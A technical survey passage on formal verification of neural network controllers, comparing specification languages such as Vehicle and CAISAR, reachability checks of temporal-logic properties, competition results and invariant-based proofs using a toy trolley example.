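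Here p is in metres. The compiler substitutes p = 2x + 2, so 0 ≤ p ≤ 0.5 becomes −1 ≤ x ≤ −0.75, and it writes the queries in terms of x without changing the network file. Vehicle can run only one verifier, Marabou, but it can also write VNN-LIB files for others. Vehicle combines the answers to the individual queries into one verdict and converts any counterexample back to the original units. It rejects products of variables, as well as requirements such as "for every position there is a motor setting that...", because Marabou cannot handle them. The error message identifies the part of the specification responsible.

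Writing the scaling into the specification makes it easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is right. Vehicle's tutorial on ACAS Xu divides the own aircraft's speed by 1,200, but the correct divisor for these networks is 1,100. The tutorial's counterexample to property 3 has a speed of 980 feet per second, which is scaled to 0.275 instead of 0.3. With the correct divisor, 0.275 corresponds to 952.5 feet per second, which is too low for the property to apply. The counterexample's heading, 3.0999973, is also just below the required 3.10. The tutorial's comments give the distance in metres, although the numbers are in feet. The type checker accepts all of this because every quantity is a real number. The verdict that the network violates property 3 is probably still correct, because this is one of the three networks on which MathWorks found the property violated.

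CAISAR, from the French research institute CEA List, extends Why3, an established platform for proving programs correct. Its specifications use Why3's language, WhyML:

```
function scale (i: int) (d: t) : t =
  (d .- (2.0:t)) ./ (2.0:t)

goal docking:
  let nn = Model.read_model "controller.onnx" in
  forall p. Vector.has_length p 1 ->
    (0.0:t) .<= p[0] .<= (0.5:t) ->
    let u = (nn @@ (Vector.mapi p scale))[0] in
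    (0.0:t) .<= u .<= (0.25:t)
```

The dots mark operations on floating-point numbers, and `@@` applies the network to a vector. The code omits the import lines. *CAISAR* (2022) presents WhyML as more trustworthy than DNNP because several verification platforms already use it.

Unlike Vehicle, which rewrites the constraints, CAISAR rewrites the network. For the trolley, it puts the subtraction and division before the first layer, producing a new ONNX file that takes its input in metres, so the query can use 0 and 0.5 directly. The same technique can merge two networks into one file, for properties that feed one network's output into another. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains that this lets CAISAR send such properties to existing, unmodified verifiers. CAISAR supports nine tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and PyRAT, and a user can compare their answers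 to the same specification.

The edited networks are harder to verify, however. Alberti and colleagues checked the ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network, first with scaled inputs and then in the original units:

| Verifier | Scaled inputs | Original units |
|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 decided | 7 decided, 3 crashes |
| PyRAT | 6 decided, 4 timeouts | 2 decided, 8 timeouts |
| Marabou | 7 decided, 2 timeouts, 1 crash | 10 crashes |
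| Marabou's Python interface | 7 decided, 2 timeouts, 1 wrong counterexample | 4 wrong counterexamples, 6 timeouts |

CAISAR's extra layers process the inputs one at a time and then join them, but verifiers are faster on whole arrays, and plain Marabou doesn't support the joining operation. A user who had only Marabou's Python interface would have seen four true properties reported as violated. These wrong counterexamples are less dangerous than wrong proofs would be, since running the original network on them exposes the error.

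Alberti and colleagues write that CAISAR closes the embedding gap. Daggitt and colleagues write that it doesn't, and Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both CAISAR and Vehicle, credit only Vehicle with doing so. They seem to disagree mostly about what closing the gap means. According to the release notes of CAISAR (2025), its ACAS Xu example has had explicit scaling functions since June 2024, so engineers can write requirements in physical units. But CAISAR doesn't connect the result to a proof about the plant, which is what Daggitt and colleagues mean by closing the gap.

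### A car in a crosswind

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate that connection with a car on a straight road six metres wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per second from one step to the next. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 metres. The controller reads the current measurement x and the previous one y, and outputs a change c in the sideways velocity. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

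No single output of the network can satisfy or violate this goal. The proof therefore uses a condition on the network that is strong enough to keep the car on the road:

if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

For example, with x = 1 and y = 0.5, the network has to output a change between −2.75 and −0.25.

To see why the condition is sufficient, let p be the current position and q the previous one. If the velocity and the wind stayed the same, the car would move by p − q again and end up at 2p − q. The controller adds c and the wind adds its change g, so the next position is 2p − q + c + g. The measurements are x = p + a and y = q + b, where a and b are the sensor errors. The condition on the network means that c = y − 2x + r for some r between −1.25 and 1.25. After substitution, p and q cancel:

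next position = b − 2a + r + g.

The car is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre line, so it is still on the road. The next measurement is within 3.25 metres, so the condition applies again at the following step. If the car starts on the centre line with no wind and no sideways velocity, the first step moves it by at most 1 metre, and by induction it stays on the road for any number of steps.

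This calculation also shows that if different equipment raised the maximum sensor error to 0.3 metres, the errors could contribute 0.9 instead of 0.75. The limit of 1.25 would then have to fall to 1.1, and the input set would have to grow to 3.3.

The network's inputs are scaled from [−4, 4] to [0, 1], so x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4. Vehicle compiles the condition into two queries, both with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. One requires the output y₀ to satisfy y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25, and the other requires y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75. For the condition to hold, Marabou has to return unsat for both. Few reviewers would recognise that these queries describe a road and a sensor.

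The proof about the car is written in Agda, an interactive theorem prover that checks every step of a person's argument. Daggitt and colleagues define the car's motion there and prove by induction that any controller that satisfies the condition keeps the car on the road. Agda cannot practically represent a large network, so Vehicle exports the controller as a function without a definition, together with the condition. According to Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda*, the exported file refers to a stored verification result. When Agda checks the file, Vehicle compares a fingerprint of the network file with the stored one, so Marabou doesn't have to run every time, and retraining the network invalidates the proof.

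The final theorem assumes that Marabou's answer and Vehicle's translation into Agda are correct and that the network's arithmetic is exact. Agda checks none of these assumptions. Vehicle's manual page *Exporting a specification to an ITP* describes further weak points. Agda may miss a change to the network within a single session. Rocq, the other supported prover, takes the condition as an axiom without checking the stored result. If the user omits the option that names the stored result, Vehicle exports the condition as an assumption, so the theorem about the car can pass the check even if nobody has verified the network.

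Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, but they believe it is the first complete proof of this kind to combine a network verifier with an interactive theorem prover.

### Training on the specification

Networks often fail to learn a property from data alone, so Vehicle can also turn a specification into a loss function, a number that training tries to reduce. The method, differentiable logic, replaces true and false with a measure of how badly the network violates the property. In DL2, one of the five logics that Vehicle implements, a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b) and "and" becomes addition. The loss of the docking requirement at one position is then

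max(0, −u) + max(0, u − 0.25).

If the trolley approaches at 0.4 metres per second, the loss is 0.15, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss is zero at any permitted speed. To handle "every position", Vehicle draws samples from the input set.

A controller can have a low loss and still violate its specification, because the violation can be small or lie between the samples. For the false claim that the small controller always outputs at least 0.001, the average loss over [−1, 1] is 0.00000025, which looks like successful training. Most batches of 1,000 random samples give a loss of exactly zero. Training usually minimises other losses at the same time, so it may also leave a small violation if doing so lowers those losses. Daggitt and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee, and that finding a method that does is an open problem.

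Using one specification for training and verification gives both the same target. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the targets often differ in practice, even for simple robustness properties. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that Vehicle's loss functions and queries correspond to the same property.

### How much of the problem is language design?

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that neural network verification is increasingly a problem of programming languages. Researchers have concentrated on faster algorithms, but a fast verifier is little use if the query doesn't express the requirement, or if the verified network differs from the one in the product. They list five things a good framework needs: an exact meaning for specifications, a way to handle the embedding gap, a link to the running implementation, proofs that an independent program can check, and training on the specification.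 None of the eight tools they compare has all five.

Some of their examples concern details that are easy to overlook. Suppose the trolley's network also reads a switch, with 0 for "empty" and 1 for "loaded". A query can require the input to be 0 or 1, but each "or" makes verification take more computation, so people usually write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. A proof for the whole interval also covers the two real cases, but a counterexample may occur at a value such as 0.5, which the switch never produces.

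A dataset is often the only available description of realistic inputs, and the specification then covers a small region around each entry. VNN-LIB cannot refer to a dataset, but Vehicle and CAISAR can load one.

VNN-LIB 2.0, which appeared after their paper, defines exactly what queries mean and lets them refer to several networks. However, writers still have to negate properties by hand, and ONNX still has no formal semantics. Queries also remain long. One line can declare an array of 792 inputs, but Roy and colleagues require every comparison to name a single entry, so a box around an image still takes 1,584 comparisons. The higher-level languages are still needed to handle datasets and training.

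The new version makes it easier to build higher-level specification languages. Daggitt's release announcement describes a standard command for starting any verifier, so a tool like Vehicle would no longer need separate code for each one. Engineers can also search the VNN-LIB solver database for verifiers that support the arithmetic and network operations they need.

Better languages don't make hard properties easy to verify. Alberti and colleagues used CAISAR to state that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than 0.125. The specification takes nine lines, and every verifier they tried ran out of time. Vehicle's ban on mixing "for every" with "there is" comes from the verifier Marabou, so a new syntax would not remove it. The argument of Cordeiro and colleagues is therefore strongest for errors in stating and connecting properties, and weaker for properties that still take too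 much computation to verify.

For a controller, the choice depends mostly on what has to happen after the property is written down:

| Situation | Language | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A few simple properties for a leading competition tool | VNN-LIB by hand | The writer negates and scales everything |
| Existing Python code for data, and a need to run older verifiers | DNNP | No types, and units are easy to mix up |
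| A proof about the plant, or training on the same property | Vehicle | Runs only Marabou |
| A comparison of several verifiers, or a chain of networks | CAISAR | Edited networks can cause timeouts, crashes and wrong counterexamples |

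## Checking a temporal property over a finite time

Most closed-loop benchmarks in the competition have deadlines between 0.4 and 40 seconds, so a verifier can follow the loop from the start to the deadline. A simulation does this for one starting state. Reachability analysis does it for a whole set of starting states at once, by computing the reachable set at each time, which contains every state the loop can be in at that time. For each control step, the tool

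1. bounds the network's output over the current set of states,
2. computes a set that contains every state to which the plant can move under those outputs, and
3. uses this set as the current set for the next step.

It then tests the sets against the formula. According to Manganaris and colleagues, researchers developed such methods by combining existing techniques for neural networks with those for plants without learned components.

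### Tracking state and action together

The simplest version bounds the state and the action separately. For the small controller, x starts in [−1, 1] and u lies in [0, 1], so x' = x − 0.5u lies in [−1.5, 1]. The true set is much smaller. The update never changes the order of two states, so it is enough to follow the two ends of the interval, which move to −1 and 0.5. Repeating both calculations gives:

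| Step | True set | State and action bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 1 | [−1, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1] |
| 2 | [−1, 0] | [−2, 1] |
| 3 | [−1, −0.5] | [−2.5, 1] |

To reach −1.5, the trolley would have to be at x = −1 while the network outputs 1, but the network outputs 0 there. This is the dependency problem again, and in a closed loop the error grows at every step. The true sets prove that x falls to −0.4 or below within three steps. The sets in the last column cannot prove this for any deadline, because their upper end stays at 1.

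The remedy in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is to treat plant and controller as one function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where f is the plant and π the controller, and to bound g directly. For the small loop, the network's output on [−1, 1] satisfies (x + 1)/2 ≤ u ≤ x + 1. Substituting these bounds into the plant equation gives

0.5x − 0.5 ≤ x' ≤ 0.75x − 0.25,

so x' lies in [−1, 0.5], which is the true set. The proof of u ≤ 1 in the first section used the constant 1 as the upper bound. That bound is better for the output alone, but here it gives only x' ≥ x − 0.5 ≥ −1.5. A tool that optimises the bounds on the action before it considers the plant can therefore lose precision.

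With several state variables, the shape of the sets matters too. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, so every state returns to where it started after eight steps. A tool that encloses each rotated square in a new upright square widens it by a factor of √2 per step, so after eight steps the computed square is 16 times too wide. Competition tools therefore use more flexible sets. For instance, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which express the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval.

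Analysis can also run backwards from the bad states. To find the starting positions from which the trolley misses a two-step deadline for reaching x ≤ −0.4, the analysis begins with x > −0.4 at step 2. Only positions above 0.1 at step 1 lead to those states, and only starting positions above 0.6 lead to positions above 0.1 at step 1. The trolley therefore misses the deadline from exactly the starting positions in (0.6, 1].

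### Testing "always" and "eventually" on sets

If the over-approximated set of reachable states at a given time lies entirely inside the region where a condition holds, the condition is true for every run at that time. If the set lies entirely outside the region, the condition is false for every run. If it lies partly inside, the answer is unknown, because the part outside the region may contain states the system can reach or may only come from over-approximation.

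"Always" holds if every set lies inside the safe region. Akinwande and colleagues let the unsafe states differ from step to step, so the same test works for a moving obstacle. But the sets must also cover the time between steps. The trolley that starts at x = 1 is at 0.5 after one second and at 0 after two, so it passes through [0.2, 0.3] without ever being there at a full second. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) covers these gaps by alternating two calculations. It first bounds the network's output at the sampling instant, then treats the action as an extra state variable with a rate of change of zero and computes sets that enclose the plant's motion during the whole control interval.

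If a reachable set extends outside the safe region, the tool needs a concrete run to show a violation. CORA, one of the competition tools, simulates random runs before attempting a proof. When a simulated run violates the formula, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors.

"Eventually" is harder to test. Take the goal [−0.6, −0.4] and the two starts 0 and 0.5:

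| Step | Run from 0 | Run from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | **−0.5** | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | **−0.5** |

Both runs visit the goal, so "eventually in the goal" is true for both starts. But they are never in the goal at the same step, so no reachable set lies inside it. The formula requires a suitable time for each start, while the set test requires one time that suits every start. As with the TORA benchmark, the test's condition is stronger, so a failed test doesn't refute the formula.

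Splitting the starting set often helps. From any start in [0, 0.1], the trolley is in the goal at step 1, and from any start in [0.3, 0.5], it is there at step 2. A tool can prove the property for both pieces by analysing them separately, but not by combining them. Starts between 0.1 and 0.3 behave differently. From 0.2, the trolley goes to −0.3 and then to −0.65, passing through the goal only between full seconds. The property is therefore false for this start in discrete time but true in continuous time.

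A test that checks each half of an "or" separately can also return unknown when the whole formula is true. For example, every state in [−1, 1] satisfies "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 0", but neither half is true for the whole set. The test confirms "until" only if there is a single time at which the right side is true for the whole set and before which the left side is true for every set.

### Four truth values for formulas on sets

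Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues developed an early method for checking STL on reachable sets instead of single runs. It represents the reachable states as a sequence of sets, which reduces the continuous-time problem to a discrete-time one. The method must compute all the sets up to the formula's horizon before it can evaluate the formula.

Lercher and Althoff (2024), in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, evaluate the formula while the reachability analysis is still running. Besides true and false, they use "unknown" when a reachable set is only partly inside a region, and "inconclusive" when the tool has not yet computed the set for a given time. The tool should continue if the result is inconclusive, but if it is unknown, further steps will not help and the tool needs tighter sets.

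To combine uncertain values, the method evaluates the formula twice, first with every uncertain value replaced by false and then with every one replaced by true. If the results agree, the uncertainty doesn't matter. The method does this separately for the two kinds of uncertainty. For "x ≤ −0.4 within 3 steps" and starts in [−1, 1], the small loop gives:

| Sets computed up to | x ≤ −0.4 on the newest set | Whole formula |
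|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | unknown | inconclusive |
| Step 1 | unknown | inconclusive |
| Step 2 | unknown | inconclusive |
| Step 3 | true | true |

With a deadline of two steps, the formula would be unknown after step 2, and the tool could stop there. Runs that start above 0.6 violate the formula, and one such run is enough to violate the requirement. The method still does not return false, because "false" for a set means that every run in it violates the formula.

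Nested formulas need more than one truth value per condition. For "always, if p then eventually q", the method computes the truth value of "eventually q" at every time, then uses these values to evaluate the outer "always".

Lercher and Althoff test the four-valued method on a bouncing ball dropped from a height of about one metre. The method proves "after at least 0.2 seconds, the height is eventually below 0.5" from the first 0.4 seconds of motion, although the formula has no deadline. Roehm and colleagues' older method cannot handle this formula because the method would have to compute sets for an infinite time. For another property, which concerns the ball falling almost to the ground, the four-valued method returns unknown with time steps of 0.01 seconds but proves the property with steps of 0.002 seconds. With the larger step, the older method returns false, as it does whenever a proof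 fails, so a user might try to repair a system that already works.

In a driving example, a car can follow one of two planned routes for the next five seconds, either staying in its lane or moving to the right lane. It must avoid other vehicles and eventually spend at least one second in the right lane. The method rejects the first route after computing one second of the car's motion and proves the property for the second after computing four. Early answers matter because the car has limited time to choose. In a third test, on a nine-dimensional biological oscillator, the sets were too loose to prove the original property. The proof succeeded only after Lercher and Althoff made the property easier to satisfy by raising a constant in the formula from 0.032 to 0.04.

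Tightening every set is wasteful when only a few of them cause the unknown result. In *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025) attach a marker to each set that makes a condition uncertain and carry the markers through the formula. If the uncertainty doesn't affect the result, as in "unknown or true", the marker disappears. Their tool then halves the time intervals of the sets whose markers remain and recomputes only those. On an oscillator with two state variables, refinement reduced the time for which the formula's truth value was uncertain from 4.5 of 7 seconds to half a second.

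At one test point, Besset and colleagues' method took 0.76 seconds, while the four-valued method in CORA took 16.1. Part of this gap comes from the software. A similar incremental method took 4.15 seconds when they implemented it in their own tool, so the markers account for a factor of about five. The oscillator has no neural network controller, so the experiment doesn't show how well the markers work when a network makes every set looser.

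Set-based checks can also verify the result of a search that gives no guarantee by itself. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) chooses a system's parameters by gradient descent on sampled runs, using time steps of one second. It then computes reachable sets for the chosen parameters and applies Lercher and Althoff's method to check the formula in continuous time and from all initial states. The paper's quadrotor has a conventional controller, but the formula it must satisfy includes a settling time, which the competition's quadrotor benchmark lacks. The altitude must be at least 0.9 metres from the first second on and must never exceed 1.4 metres.

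### Turning the formula into a network

The margin of an STL formula over a run consists of minima and maxima, and a ReLU network can compute both exactly. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, use the identity

max(a, b) = 0.5 · [ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)].

With a = −1.4 and b = −0.9, for example, the four terms are 0, 2.3, 0 and 0.5, so the result is 0.5 · (0 − 2.3 + 0 + 0.5) = −0.9. The formula for the minimum differs only in its signs. Hashemi and colleagues call the resulting network STL2NN. It involves no training. To find the largest of many values, STL2NN compares them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, so doubling the length of the run adds one round of comparisons.

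A second network computes the run. It contains one copy of the controller and the plant for each step, and it passes all the earlier states along unchanged. Connecting the two gives a single network that reads a starting state and outputs the margin of the run from there. The closed-loop property has now become a single-network property:

for every starting state in X, the output is greater than 0.

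For the small loop and the property "x ≤ −0.4 within 3 steps", this network's output ranges over exactly [0.1, 0.6] for starting values in [−1, 1], so the property holds. The output is lowest when the loop starts at x = 1.

This construction avoids the problem with "eventually" because the network takes the maximum over time separately for each starting state, so the runs can reach the goal at different times. For the goal [−0.6, −0.4], it outputs 0.1 for both starting states, 0 and 0.5. The formula adds no imprecision of its own, but a verifier that bounds the output loosely can still fail to prove the property.

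This approach requires a large network. For a run of 100 steps, the network that computes the run has 900 layers, while STL2NN has 15. Hashemi and colleagues bound the output in two ways. The exact method splits the set of values at every ReLU that could be either active or inactive, and the approximate method encloses both cases in one larger set.

| Property | Method | Bounds on the margin | Verdict | Time |
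|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and avoid two regions, 100 steps | exact | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | holds | 1,167 s |
| | approximate | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | unknown | 35 s |
| The same type of property in three dimensions, 50 steps | exact | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | holds | 1,903 s |
| | approximate | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | unknown | 43 s |
| Restore the safe distance to the car ahead, 53 steps | exact | 15.9 to 38.5 | holds | 260 s |
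| | approximate | 11.7 to 41.7 | holds | 24 s |

The approximate method is sufficient when the margin is large. In the cruise control example, the formula requires that whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the car restores the safe distance plus two metres within 0.3 seconds. A margin of 15.9 means that the gap never falls below the safe distance, since no car could gain that much distance in 0.3 seconds. The proof therefore doesn't test whether the controller can recover from an unsafe gap.

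Another experiment shows how sensitive such formulas are to their time limits. An object has to visit four regions in order, each within a time window counted from the previous visit. The property holds when the window for the last region is 8 to 9 steps. When that window is 9 to 10 steps, the exact bounds on the margin are −0.327 and 0.104, so some starting states violate the property.

The exact method requires the controller to be a ReLU network and the plant to be either linear or a ReLU network. In most of these experiments, the plant is a network trained on about a million state changes generated from equations. The proof applies only to that trained network, and only at the sampling instants.

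For networks with other activation functions, Hashemi and colleagues combine sampling with a limit on how quickly the margin can change. In the small loop, moving the start by some distance changes the margin by at most that distance. Dividing [−1, 1] into 25 pieces of width 0.08 gives 26 endpoints to simulate. The margin is at least 0.1 at every endpoint, and every start is within 0.08 of an endpoint, so the margin is positive everywhere, which proves the property. The hard part is finding a good limit, because one that is too high requires many more pieces. For a quadrotor, Hashemi and colleagues divided the starting set into 64 cubes, most of which took about 40 minutes each.

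Mixed-integer linear programming is another exact approach. It describes the whole run by linear constraints. Each ReLU at each step gets a 0-or-1 variable that selects one of its two linear cases, so three steps of the small loop need six such variables. If no values satisfy the constraints together with "x > −0.4 at steps 0 to 3", the deadline property holds.

The constraints can also describe a plant that may respond in several ways to the same action. Bounded versions of computation tree logic (CTL), which describes branching futures, can then express "whatever the plant does, the agent stays safe for five steps" and "some sequence of responses leads to the goal within five steps". If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide every such question.

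### Results of the 2026 competition

Four tools took part in the closed-loop competition described by Sasaki and colleagues, which has 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several instances, with different controllers or starting states. The result tables contain the following verdicts:

| Tool | Holds | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
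| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The totals don't rank the tools, because each team chose which instances to list. The immrax team also assumed that the network reacts continuously instead of at sampling instants. Differences between the other three are easier to see on individual instances:

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, standard controller | holds, 411.6 s | holds, 134.9 s | not proved |
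| Navigation, robustly trained controller | holds, 2.3 s | holds, 22.5 s | holds, 7.6 s |
| TORA, remain | holds, 9.0 s | holds, 2.9 s | holds, 65.6 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown | holds, 67.3 s | holds, 824.7 s |
| Quadrotor | holds, 33.4 s | holds, 3,465.8 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | not listed | unknown |

The navigation pair shows how much a controller's training affects verification. Both networks have the same size and must satisfy the same formula, but the second was trained by updating the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the property about 180 times faster for this second network, and CROWN-Reach six times faster. The standard controller also satisfies the formula but is harder to verify. CORA had to split the starting set for this controller repeatedly, and CROWN-Reach divided it into 640 pieces, compared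 with 25 for the set-trained controller.

The names of the double pendulum controllers are misleading. The "less robust" controller satisfies its formula, while three tools found a violation for the "more robust" one. These results do not show which controller is better, because the formula for the "more robust" controller allows a smaller range of angles and speeds.

In VerticalCAS, the benchmark about keeping two aircraft more than 100 feet apart, a set of networks advises a pilot who is descending towards an intruder 129 to 133 feet below. CORA and CROWN-Reach used two fixed rules for the pilot's response. The "middle" rule takes the middle of the accelerations that the advisory permits, and the "worst" rule takes the one that brings the aircraft closer together. Both tools obtained the same verdicts:

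| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | holds | holds |
| −22.5 | holds | violated |
| −25.5 | violated | violated |
| −28.5 | violated | violated |

JuliaReach used only the middle rule, and its results match that column. No advisory could have prevented the violations in the last two rows. The strongest climb in the benchmark is an acceleration of one third of gravity. If an aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, and the pilot applies that acceleration immediately, the separation still falls to 108.9 feet after one second and 99.5 feet after two, which violates the formula. An initial descent of 28.5 feet per second leaves even less separation. A proof under the worst rule also doesn't necessarily cover every pilot, because getting closer now can trigger a stronger advisory later.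 Checking all the choices over the ten steps could require following up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of accelerations.

CORA's 14 positive verdicts include the cart-pole benchmark, but only for a smaller starting set. Each side is 40% of its original length, which in four dimensions leaves about 2.6% of the volume. CROWN-Reach lists a "balancing" instance, probably the same benchmark, as unknown. JuliaReach also proved two properties for smaller starting sets, but its results list both as unknown. The quadrotor proof used ranges a hundredth of their original size. The spacecraft docking proof used half the original range of starting velocities, which raises the smallest starting margin from 0.007 to about 0.205.

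*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous competition, which had the same 12 benchmarks and a fifth tool, NNV. The verdicts of the four returning tools have hardly changed since then, and the main improvement is speed. JuliaReach, for example, now needs 14 minutes instead of 40 for the "less robust" double pendulum.

All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The number of control steps can be a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so a tool has to bound the network's output 500 times in a row, and each time can make the computed sets looser. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools fail on the benchmark.

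## Proving "always" with no time limit

A cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) point out in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. A step-by-step check covers only the steps it computes. If a disturbance can push the state of the small system by up to 0.1 in either direction at every step, and x starts in [−1, 1], the property "x never falls below −1.5" holds for five steps and fails at the sixth. The network outputs 0 when x is −1 or below, so nothing counteracts the disturbance, and six downward pushes of 0.1 take the state from −1 to −1.6. A check that stopped after five steps would miss this failure, and checking any larger number of steps would still not rule out a failure at the next one.

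### Induction

Induction needs only one step. It uses an inductive invariant, which is a set I of states that meets three conditions:

1. Every starting state is in I.
2. Every state in I is safe.
3. If a state is in I, the next state is in I too.

A run starts in I by condition 1 and stays in I after every step by condition 3, so it is safe at every step by condition 2.

For the small controller without the disturbance, let I be [−1, 1]. As the reachable sets in the previous section showed, one step takes I to [−1, 0.5], which is inside I. This proves □(−1 ≤ x ≤ 1), so the trolley never passes the dock or runs off the far end of the track.

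A network verifier can check condition 3. A violation is a state in I whose next state is outside I, and the next state depends on both the input and the output of the network. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this directly (again without the version line):

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or
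  (< (- X[0] (* 0.5 Y[0])) -1.0)
  (> (- X[0] (* 0.5 Y[0])) 1.0)))
```

The answer is unsat. With `<=` in place of `<` it would be sat, because the state −1 stays at −1. To include the disturbance, the writer moves the two thresholds inwards by 0.1, to −0.9 and 0.9, which makes the answer sat, for example at x = −1.

### What a failed attempt shows

If condition 3 fails, the proposed set is not an invariant, but the controller may still be safe. For example, suppose the property is "x never enters [1.2, 1.4]", again with starts in [−1, 1]. The obvious candidate for I is the set of all safe states, which is everything outside [1.2, 1.4], but it fails condition 3 because it contains 1.8, and the next state after 1.8 is 1.3. The loop never reaches 1.8 from its starts, though, and the smaller set [−1, 1] proves the property. Failing to find an invariant therefore doesn't show whether the controller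 is safe, and only a run from an allowed start to an unsafe state shows a violation.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents two automatic ways to search for invariants. One computes the set of states reachable at each step from the initial states, and stops when the newest set adds no new states. For the small loop, this search stops after one step when the initial states are [−1, 1], but it never stops when the only initial state is x = 1, because every step produces a new state.

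The other search starts with the set of all possible states and applies the loop repeatedly until only safe states remain. If the possible states are [−2, 2], one step leaves [−2, 1.5] and two steps leave [−2, 1]. So x ≤ 1 is true from step 2 on, wherever the run started. The first two states of the run from x = 1 are 1 and 0.5, which also satisfy x ≤ 1, so "always x ≤ 1" holds for this run.

### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

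With several state variables, engineers usually describe the invariant by a function instead of listing its boundaries. A barrier function B assigns a number to each state and must satisfy three inequalities, where x' is the next state under the network's action:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
- B(x') ≤ 0 for every x with B(x) ≤ 0.

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant, so □¬(unsafe) holds. For the small loop, B(x) = |x| − 1 gives the invariant [−1, 1]. If the plant evolves in continuous time, a common version of the third condition requires B to have a negative rate of change wherever B(x) = 0, so no run can leave the invariant.

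A Lyapunov function V proves that the loop converges to a target state x*. On a region around the target, usually the states with V(x) ≤ c for some number c, it must satisfy:

- V(x*) = 0, and the loop stays at x* once it is there.
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region.
- V(x') < V(x) for every other x in the region.

The last inequality also keeps the run inside the region, because V never rises above c. If the functions are continuous and the region is closed and bounded, every run that starts there converges to x*. In temporal logic, this means ◇□(the distance to x* is at most ε) holds for every ε > 0, so the engineer doesn't have to choose one band in advance.

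For the small loop, the target is −1 and V(x) = x + 1 works on [−1, 1]. Each step halves V when x ≤ 0 and reduces it by 0.5, which is at least a quarter of its value, when x ≥ 0. After n steps, V is therefore at most 2 · 0.75ⁿ. The trolley is within 0.2 metres of the dock when V ≤ 0.1, so this bound guarantees a settling time of 11 seconds. The bound is correct but loose, since the true settling time from the far end is six seconds. The restriction to [−1, 1] matters because at −1.1 the network outputs 0 and the loop stays there forever.

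### Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026

Barrier and Lyapunov conditions concern one step, so tools for single networks can check them once somebody has built the plant into the network file. Two benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues do this:

| | cersyve | lsnc_relu |
|---|---|---|
| What the query concerns | a safety certificate | a Lyapunov function |
| Networks | 12 | 1 |
| Parameters per network | about 1,000 to 4,000 | 275 |
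| State variables | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| Queries | 12 | 80 |
| Verdicts | 6 hold, 6 violated | 68 hold, 12 violated |
| Tools that decided every query | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck |

A cersyve certificate is a trained network that serves as the barrier function. Each file combines it with the plant, the controller and the safety constraints. The input set is the whole bounded state space. The two inequalities in the output condition require that every state the certificate accepts satisfies the constraints and leads to a next state that it also accepts. These are conditions 2 and 3 of an invariant. Condition 1, that the starting states are accepted, is missing, so a certificate that accepted no states would pass. The user has to check that condition separately.

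The benchmark includes a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one for each control task. The pre-trained certificates probably fail and the fine-tuned ones hold, which would explain the even split between the verdicts. A violated query means the certificate is wrong, but the controller may still be safe. SuperSimple, a minimal tool that never splits the input set, found all six violations but proved none of the six valid certificates.

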